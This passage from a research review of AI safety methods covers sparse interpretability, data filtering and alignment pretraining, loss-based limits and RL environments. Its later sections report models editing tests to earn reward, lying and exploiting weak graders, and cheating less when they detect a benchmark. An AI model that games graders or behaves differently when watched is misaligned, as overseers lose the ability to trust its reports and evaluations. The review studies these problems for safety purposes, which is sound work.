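Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software could remove some of this inefficiency, but AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they cannot easily skip zeros scattered at random. Under the same scaling law, with a floor of 0.6, a hundredfold drop in efficiency would raise Astra's loss from 0.761 to about 0.92, slightly worse than GPT-4's. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to reach the frontier. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while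 keeping the models readable.

Weight-sparse training easily passes the ratio test, since it reduces capability and makes small models easier to understand. But it takes too much compute to use on the models that most need oversight, so it can contribute to safety only by giving researchers sparse models to study. Researchers could train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. In a first test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other type. A second test worked less well. The researchers suggest building sparse counterparts for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, which would take far less work than explaining a whole model.

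*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides further evidence that weight-sparse models can be interpreted. It reports explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights, far more than in dense models. All of this work still concerns simple behaviour. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they explained by hand, and they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

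### Cheaper ways to build in readability

Anthropic had tried a much gentler restriction three years earlier. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed only the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a total taken over the whole layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

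With the SoLU activation function, three neurons with inputs of 4, 1 and 1 have outputs of about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05. A strongly active neuron suppresses the others, which encourages the network to give each concept its own neuron. In blinded tests, people could name what a neuron responded to substantially more often than in ordinary models. The abstract of *Softmax Linear Units* reports "little to no" loss of performance, so a developer could adopt the method with almost no sacrifice in capability. However, the paper also reports evidence of superposition and warns that SoLU might make some concepts clearer by hiding others. If so, counting readable neurons overstates the gain in safety, because an auditor needs to find the concepts that are hardest to see.

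The largest recent attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they inserted a concept module between the main network and the final layer that scores possible tokens. They first built software that labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts. The module learns to express the network's last internal state as the sum of a part $k$ made from these labelled concepts, a part $u$ made from about 100,000 further concepts that the model finds for itself, and a remainder $\varepsilon$. If $W_y$ is the row of the final layer for token $y$, the score of that token is

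$$\text{score}(y) = k \cdot W_y + u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

If a token gets 5 points from labelled concepts, 3 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the remainder, concepts account for 8/9 of its score, or 89%. For Steerling-8B, this share averaged 88%. The team tried removing the remainder, which would have made the share 100% by definition, but the model's performance fell too much, so they kept it.

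Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, and concluded that interpretability reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. Their data do not establish this. The concept library is the same size for every model, so the module makes up 89% of the parameters at 10 million parameters and 4% at 8 billion. As the team recognises, this handicaps the smallest models and makes the reduction in performance seem to shrink with scale. In the models that predict the next token, adding the module lowered the fitted floor on loss from 1.86 to 1.19 nats. It is hard to believe that interpretability caused this drop, which is more likely an artefact of the fit. Steerling-8B's loss was also 0.11 nats higher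 than predicted by extrapolating from the small models. With an error that large, the extrapolation cannot show whether a leading developer would accept the true reduction in performance.

The safety gain is uncertain too. Late in pretraining, the labelled and unlabelled parts began to carry overlapping information, which makes it harder to attribute an output to either. Amplifying a concept inside the pretrained model made it appear more strongly in the text than prompting for it did, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the tested concepts never activated at any strength. The team added a further training stage to address these problems.

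Compared with training an ordinary model of the same size, this work probably passes the displacement test, because it makes the model somewhat more readable without obviously making it more capable. Its metrics measure how accurately the module identifies concepts and how much of the output those concepts account for, but not how the layers below, which do most of the computing, arrived at them.

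### Short explanations

Compression can also be used to judge explanations of a trained network. Researchers often explain a model's activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. They usually look for the dictionary that needs the fewest active features. If that were the only criterion, the best dictionary would have a separate entry for every possible input. Only one feature would be active at a time, but the dictionary would just catalogue the inputs without explaining the model's activity.

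Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed minimum description length as a better criterion. Among dictionaries that reconstruct the activity equally well, they prefer the one that lets a sender transmit it in the fewest bits. With $L_0$ active features out of $D$, and $B$ bits for the strength of each, a rough upper limit is

$$\text{description length} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

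A typical dictionary for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active at a time. At 7 bits per strength, sending the active features takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the 768 raw activations. The paper gives 13,993 bits for the catalogue with one entry per input, but it multiplies by the 7 bits where its own formula adds them. The formula gives only 2,006, so the ordinary dictionary still needs fewer bits, but by a smaller margin. The comparison also slightly favours the dictionary, because its reconstruction of the activations has some error.

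The criterion becomes more useful when two sensible dictionaries compete. Suppose 10% of tokens are in French and 10% come from legal documents. One dictionary has features for "French" and "legal". The other has three features, for "French only", "legal only" and "French and legal". If $H(p)$ is the entropy of a feature that is active with probability $p$, and $q$ is the share of tokens that are both French and legal, the description lengths are

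$$\text{two features: } 2H(0.1), \qquad \text{three features: } 2H(0.1-q) + H(q)$$

| Tokens both French and legal | Dictionary | Active features per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Two features | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% | Three features | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% | Two features | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% | Three features | 0.12 | 0.685 |

Counting active features always favours the three-feature dictionary. Description length favours it only when French and legal text occur together often enough to justify a separate feature for the combination. When they overlap by chance, the two general features give a shorter explanation, which most people would also find more natural.

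Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The sparsest dictionaries contained what looked like whole memorised digits, and the least sparse contained tiny fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description contained pen strokes, which many digits share. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a reader be able to understand each feature separately, which ordinary compression does not. Without this condition, the criterion could select a code that is short but unreadable.

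### Taking the weights apart

A dictionary of activations describes what a network represents at each point, but not how its weights produce the next representation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied description length to the weights themselves. They split a network's parameters into components that must meet three conditions:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original parameters.
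- Minimality: each input needs as few of them as possible.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little of the network's machinery as possible.

If a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, for example, one component should hold that fact, even if the fact is spread over several layers. Removing the component should change the output only when the fact matters. The method recovered the right components, with small errors, in three toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

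Later in 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues reduced the compute the method needs and tested it by removing unneeded components in random combinations. Their 2026 version uses an adversary to search for the most damaging combination. The adversary is meant to rule out lookup tables, in which each training example has its own component that reproduces the right output for that example alone. A lookup table would look perfectly faithful and minimal, but it fails if any combination of unneeded components has to be harmless, because its components interfere with one another's examples.

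Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this version to a language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each token. Many have a recognisable function, and some work across several attention heads, which was hard to explain with earlier methods. They also changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing one piece by hand.

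The original model has a loss of 2.71 nats. The loss is 2.72 with all the pieces, but between 2.94 and 3.02 with only those the method marks as necessary. The original model had already reached 3.02 after 8% of its training. Because a few decisive tokens hardly affect the average loss, an explanation that raises it by 0.3 nats could easily omit the cause of a rare but dangerous action. The adversary could also still find combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal completely changed the output.

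Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem. Their method shortens the description of the weights that the model uses on a given input, but an auditor wants a short description of the computation, and nobody has a good general measure of how simple a computation is. In an online announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they nevertheless call the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale.

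Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition leave the original model unchanged, so a developer can adopt them without increasing the model's loss, though the explanation takes computing and research time. Their ratio of safety gains to capability gains looks good for now, partly because both gains are small. One early result hints that these methods can also improve capability. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same 67-million-parameter model, further training worked better when it changed only the one piece associated with German. If better explanations show developers which part of a network to train, they will make models more capable as well as easier to inspect.

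### From induction heads to a new architecture

The clearest case of spillover began at Anthropic in 2022, when Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again. The Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes Anthropic's interpretability research, describes the work as exploring whether these heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning.

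Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this explanation to design a new architecture that would improve on existing state-space models, which carry a compact summary forward from token to token. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the computation, but only slightly more than doubles it for a state-space model. However, state-space models had a higher loss on text, and it was not clear why.

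The researchers gave small versions of each network two artificial tests based on the work on induction heads. The network had to recall what followed a special symbol earlier in a sequence in one test, and which value went with a given key in the other. Existing state-space models did badly, so the researchers designed a layer called H3 with the two abilities they lacked. One part of H3 stores recent tokens, and another stores selected tokens for longer. Multiplying their outputs by the current input lets the network compare tokens. The researchers then trained larger versions, with about 125 million parameters, on web text.

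| Network | Recall after a symbol | Recall by key | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.6 |

H3 lowered the loss by 0.13 nats per token compared with Gated State Spaces. That is a large improvement, and it came from a test that needs only a two-layer network. H3 combined with two attention layers beat the Transformer. But Gated State Spaces trailed H3 by only 0.01 nats when it also had two attention layers. Attention supplies the missing recall by itself, so the insight mattered most to people who wanted to do without attention.

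People disagree about how much this added to the capability of leading models. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, knew of other advances that researchers had credited to interpretability, but of none that had reached the best models. However, Tri Dao, one of H3's lead developers, later created Mamba with Albert Gu, and Mamba's design builds on H3's. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* takes a broader view of interpretability and credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models.

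The work on induction heads therefore has a less certain ratio than weight-sparse training, even though it changed no model and did not increase loss. It explained why one kind of network predicts better than another, which is what someone trying to lower the loss needs to know. The string-closing circuit is much less useful to someone designing a network.

### Whether to publish

H3 was one of the reasons Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* in 2023, according to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. They concluded that there is no general answer, and that whether to publish depends mainly on how much a result helps alignment relative to capability.

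Some commenters thought this too cautious. They argued that very few people worked on interpretability and many worked on capability, so a published result would speed up interpretability proportionally much more. Another argument was that software libraries become good because thousands of people report faults and make small changes, which cannot happen if a few trusted groups keep the tools to themselves. One commenter preferred a future in which capability was six months further ahead but everyone could look inside their models.

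The strongest objection came from a commenter who argued that understanding and capability are "all one tech tree", and that interpretability had added little to capability only because it did not yet work. A tool that let someone read AlphaGo's method of playing Go and rewrite it by hand as an ordinary program would, in the commenter's view, greatly help alignment, but it would help anyone building a stronger system just as much. The commenter expected the two benefits to grow roughly in proportion, and doubted that researchers could tell in advance which insights would favour safety.

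Weight-sparse Transformers are a counterexample to strict proportionality, because they produce the clearest circuits of any method here but are far less efficient. They don't refute the wider claim, because those circuits come from small models doing simple tasks. The objection is most convincing for a tool that could fully explain a frontier model, but no such tool exists.

Another commenter, who teaches at a university, argued that colleagues who publish a steady stream of work on capability would switch to interpretability if it were interesting and prestigious. They would probably choose topics that served both purposes, which the commenter still considered progress. This argument requires open publication, because academics will not join a field whose results they cannot read or publish. It still allows researchers to withhold a particular result that shows how to lower the loss, such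 as a diagnosis of why an architecture that uses less compute falls short.

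## Choosing what a model learns to predict

Instead of restricting how a network computes, a developer can leave the network alone and change its data. Loss is always loss on some particular text, and the loss on a mixture is the average of the losses on its parts, weighted by their share of the tokens:

$$L = \sum_d w_d L_d$$

Here $w_d$ is the share of domain $d$ and $L_d$ is the model's loss on it. Suppose text about dangerous pathogens makes up 0.1% of a test set, and a model trained without any such text has a loss of 2.5 nats on it instead of 1.5. Its loss on the whole set is 0.001 nats higher, which is too small to notice. A model can therefore predict very well overall and still lack knowledge of a subject its developers chose to leave out.

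### Leaving out hazardous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their full filter had two steps:

1. Software searched every document for terms on a list of technical words. About 91% of documents contained too few of these terms to need checking and went straight into the training data.
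2. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total.

They tested the models on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version, and their scores on general knowledge and common sense showed no clear decline.

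The filtering was also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further, for 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles weakened circuit breaking, but did not give the filtered models the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

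Filtering does not always work so completely. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic. This reduced the models' above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by a third. On a test with four options, for example, where guessing scores 25%, a score of 55% would fall to 45%.

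### Filtering individual tokens

A document filter discards harmless sentences along with harmful ones, and it misses short harmful passages in otherwise harmless documents. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

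The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to label a sample of text, marking the tokens that activated its medical features. They then trained a small classifier on this sample. It uses the context of each token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. During pretraining, a placeholder replaced each token the classifier labelled medical, and the training loss excluded the model's predictions at those positions.

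Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they estimated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, it would need about 30 times less to match document filtering and 7,000 times less to match token filtering. Under the scaling law from the earlier examples, filtering therefore multiplies the medical loss above the floor by 1.7 and 3.8 respectively. The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it appears to depend on extending a fitted curve. An ordinary model trained with that little computation would have about 22 million parameters, roughly a third as many as the smallest model in the study.

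The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They lost a little knowledge of biology and showed no clear loss in other subjects. They were also easier to train to refuse medical questions. After this training, they refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones, whereas the document-filtered model refused medical and ordinary questions at similar rates.

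In these experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but only in comparison with unfiltered models of the same size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters, and noted that the larger filtered models were still better at the removed subject in absolute terms. If a developer uses 100 times as much computation and the slowdown from filtering grows from 10-fold to 30-fold, the filtered model's knowledge of the subject still improves as if computation had increased 33-fold. Whether a model can help someone cause harm depends on its absolute ability, so the growing gap between filtered and unfiltered models is less reassuring than it sounds.

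Roland and colleagues' method confines knowledge of each hazardous subject to a separate module, which the developer can delete. One training run with four modules gives sixteen possible models, so a vetted laboratory could use a version that includes virology while everyone else uses one without it. When half of the training data had no labels, the method isolated the hazardous subjects better than filtering did.

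### How a filtered model regains the knowledge

People who can download a model's parameters can train it on what its developers left out of the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a billion-parameter model on data filtered to remove medical text, then measured how much medical text it needed before its loss on medical papers matched that of a model trained on unfiltered data. It needed about 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. They then added active suppression, in which one step after every 50 steps of pretraining raised the model's loss on a sample of the removed documents. With suppression, the model needed 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as after document filtering alone but only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

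These amounts are tiny compared with the 300 million tokens in O'Brien's experiment, probably partly because the two studies measured different things. A model can lower its average loss on medical papers by learning their vocabulary and format, while O'Brien's questions required particular facts. Recovering the dangerous part of the knowledge may therefore take more training than the number of tokens needed to match a loss suggests.

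People can get around filtering without retraining the model by giving it the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in front of each question, the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. This weakness is serious in an agent that can search the web, but it matters less when the user could have found and understood the same passage without the model.

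A capable model might also infer things that were not in its training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter, and whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. Anthropic also warns that some abilities with both good and harmful uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The theory of prediction gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, because a better predictor is better at inferring what its text does not state.

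Developers also have a commercial reason to keep their data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that, with enough computation, training on everything may work better than filtering out low-quality text. The paper doesn't study filtering for safety, but a company that stops filtering for quality may be less willing to remove good biology papers for safety.

Filtering out hazardous knowledge, such as virology, removes a particular hazard with few drawbacks. It does not change the balance between safety and agentic capability, because a filtered model can plan, write code and use tools as well as before, and it does not need the missing knowledge to deceive the people who oversee it.

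### Text about AI

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, than for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that filtering is more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Researchers have had more success changing a model's behaviour by adding text than by removing it.

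In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to misbehave from reading about AI systems that misbehave. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, changing only the text about AI. Two received extra synthetic stories, articles and textbook passages, making up about 1% of their data. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. No synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the last column.

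| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios the synthetic text covered | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Some of this difference remained after later training. When the researchers prompted the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged data. It also scored about 4 percentage points lower on average on tests of general ability. But choosing between two written options is very different from acting, and these models were too weak to be tested as agents.

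OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* ran that test on a stronger model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on Tice's aligned documents, one on the misaligned documents and one on neither, then gave all three the same RL on reasoning tasks. On Tice's own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences between them. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on either kind of document generally behaved as well as or better than the model trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, for instance on programming tasks that were impossible to pass without cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that reading about misalignment, even in stories where the AI behaves badly, may make the subject more prominent to the model and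 so help it learn good behaviour later.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found another weakness, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a shipping office whose clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and trained a model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the cheapest bid led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Both versions endorsed the charter at about the same rate in conversation, so an auditor who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

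Other results are more favourable. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents explaining the principles they should follow, then on examples of good behaviour. With either 1,250 or 80,000 examples, this reduced misbehaviour in agentic tests more than training on the examples alone. Baines and colleagues also cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have) can improve an agent's behaviour in new situations, and that the improvement can persist through RL.

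Timing may explain some of the disagreement. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments by a well-behaved assistant into about 10% of pretraining documents. Including the comments from the start reduced risky choices more than adding them at the end did, even on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. The advantage was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 for one with 3 billion that was also trained on five times as much text. OpenAI added its documents only after pretraining. Tice and colleagues, however, found that late insertion worked almost as well as early insertion, and the gains in Minder's study shrank when later training did not match the personality in the comments.

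Text about AI is a more promising way to change the balance than filtering out hazardous knowledge, because it is meant to affect what an agent tries to do and seems to add little or no capability. The evidence is good for answers to questions but mixed for agents, which matter here. Filtering might help oversight directly if it removes detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, which Tice and colleagues note could help the model infer when someone is watching.

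### Predicting storms and genomes

Developers could also leave out the data that teach a model to act. Records of agents at work probably helped make Qin and colleagues' base model a better agent, so omitting them might make a model a much worse agent without making it much less knowledgeable. But RL could later teach the model this skill, and ordinary text would still describe many people pursuing goals.

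A narrow scientific predictor is the clearest case of prediction without agency, because there are no people in its data. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which the company described in *Nature* in August 2026, predicts the path and strength of storms. It has no author to imitate and no character whose aims it could adopt. Its forecasts can't become self-fulfilling, as a forecast of a bank run can, because storms don't react to them.

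The model is very good at this one task. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), it can give an extra day of warning. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September it had predicted that year's storm tracks more accurately than any other publicly available model or the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, describes the case of Hurricane Isaias in October. Conventional models at first predicted that the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the beginning that it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. Improving the model's forecasts does not give anyone a better software agent. DeepMind has released the forecasting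 model openly, which would be a much harder decision for a general model of similar quality.

Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its collaborators, applies the same kind of self-supervised prediction to DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that, without training on the task, the model predicts how mutations affect gene function, including mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Researchers also found features inside the model that match biological structures, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene. Biologists had already mapped these structures, so the researchers could check their interpretation of the features independently of the model.

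But a predictor that isn't an agent can still be dangerous if people misuse it. The narrowness of Evo 2's data keeps it from becoming an agent, but it can generate new sequences as well as judge existing ones. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* explains that its developers therefore excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from the data. They also published the model's parameters, so this safeguard depends on how hard it is to restore the missing knowledge.

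Narrow predictors do change the balance between capability and safety, since they provide useful predictions with almost no agentic capability. Scientist AI aims for the same benefit while keeping general knowledge. Narrow models lack that knowledge, so the hurricane model cannot plan an evacuation and Evo 2 cannot run a laboratory. Companies that want AI to write software or run offices will keep building general agents, however good narrow models become. Work on a narrow predictor is differentially safe mainly when it displaces work on general models, for example when a researcher improves storm forecasts instead of lowering a language model's loss.

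## Whether to limit prediction or reinforcement learning

A researcher who stops working to lower a language model's loss is more likely to switch to reinforcement learning (RL) than to storm forecasting. Whether research on prediction favours safety therefore depends heavily on whether prediction or RL is the safer way to make a general model more capable. The same question underlies the dispute between Pachocki and Kaplan over limits based on prediction.

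### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on a loss that none of their models will go below until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His argument, which 机器之心 and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) both summarise, has five steps:

1. The loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number.
2. Benchmarks stop being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly, while the loss has remained informative for years.
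3. Drops in the loss have come with abilities that nobody was testing for, so a limit on loss can guard against dangers that no benchmark covers.
4. A developer knows a model's loss before RL begins.
5. Companies can therefore agree on a limit, stop there until oversight reaches a named milestone, and then set the next limit.

The limits would also draw on other measurements. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that companies would agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims.

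Measuring a model before RL matters because a limit on finished models takes effect late. By the time a company has tested an agent and found it too capable, the agent already exists and employees may be using it. If the company measures the base model first, it can stop before training it to act.

The claim about early warning is weaker, because nobody knew beforehand which loss would matter for mathematics. KIberblick reports that Pachocki suspects nobody is yet testing for the abilities he expects at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. His suspicion is a reason for caution, but it does not show where to set a limit.

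Pachocki thinks the matter is urgent because the mathematical results arrived so abruptly. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

Loss has a clear advantage over computation, the measure lawmakers already use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model by a training run of $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, as 机器之心 notes, and most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without crossing that threshold, because better methods now account for most of the gains. Better pretraining methods lower the loss without adding computation, so a limit on loss would take them into account.

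Outside reactions were mostly favourable. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Cotra, who called perplexity a natural basis for limits under many possible schemes. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one metric among several, but thinks it leaves out at least half of what matters because it covers only pretraining.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan makes the same complaint, pointing out that any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki concedes that reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering the loss. The mismatch also occurs in the opposite direction, since the sevenfold acceleration in loss that Cotra and Denain found in 2026 was not matched by one in ECI.

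Kaplan also argues that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. 机器之心 lists several ways to do it:

- Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change the schedule so that part of this drop comes after the measurement.
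- It could add a second training objective, or use text diffusion, in which a model restores many hidden tokens at once instead of predicting the next one.
- It could let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data.

None of these has to weaken the model that RL produces. Customers and employees never use the loss directly, so nobody minds if it gets worse. To lower a score such as the ECI, a company would have to make its product worse or lie, and auditors could catch a lie more easily.

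The earlier experiment on weight decay supports this objection, because the setting that raised a small model's loss by 0.097 nats also improved its results after further training. By comparison, the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's code was 0.143 nats. The two figures come from different text and very different models, but a company could plausibly choose such a setting for good reasons and still hide much of its progress.

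Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards heavier RL on smaller, cheaper base models. They might also add next-token prediction to the RL stage, where it would not count towards the limit. He thinks this approach would make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions.

### How a flawed grader teaches cheating

An RL environment is a task and the software that grades attempts at it. Anthropic uses thousands of them and, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

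Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and the grader checks only whether a set of tests passes. The agent can earn the reward by repairing the program or by editing the tests. If it repairs the program in 20% of attempts and edits the tests in 1%, cheating accounts for about 5% of the attempts that earn a reward. A weaker model might repair the program in only 0.1% of attempts and still edit the tests in 1%. Cheating would account for 91% of its rewarded attempts, so RL would mostly teach it to cheat.

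This is a good reason to worry about heavy RL on small base models, which would face more tasks they cannot do honestly. But developers tend to give stronger models harder tasks, and a stronger model may find more ways to cheat. A better base model therefore helps only if its honest success rate rises faster than its opportunities for cheating.

The damage can spread beyond the flawed task. A model may become score-seeking, pursuing high scores in general instead of what its developers wanted. Training on sabotaged code made models express malice, and a model rewarded for cheating may similarly learn that the Assistant is a character who cheats. If a company has 3,000 environments and 1% are flawed, 30 of them could have this effect.

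### Four models and their audit scores

Kaplan's evidence that better base models are safer comes from four Claude models that went through later training in the same batch. Their scores come from Anthropic's automated alignment audits, as reported by 机器之心.

| Model, from weakest base to strongest | Misaligned behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
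| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan attributes this to stronger base models generalising better from alignment training. If base model strength made no difference, the four scores would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. The models shared a batch, so the pattern is also unlikely to come from Anthropic improving its methods between releases. However, the models may have had different amounts of RL or different environments.

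Kaplan warns about a small base model with enough RL to match a large one, and none of the four is that kind of model. His scores compare weaker models with stronger ones after similar training, whereas the policy question concerns equally capable models built in different ways. GPT-4.5 and o1 are closer to the right comparison. Their AECI scores are only 5.5 points apart, but GPT-4.5 reached its score through better prediction and o1 through RL and longer reasoning. Audits of several such pairs would test Kaplan's claim much more directly.

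Kaplan calls his evidence preliminary and points out that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

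The effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. In other tasks, Fable 5.2 seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

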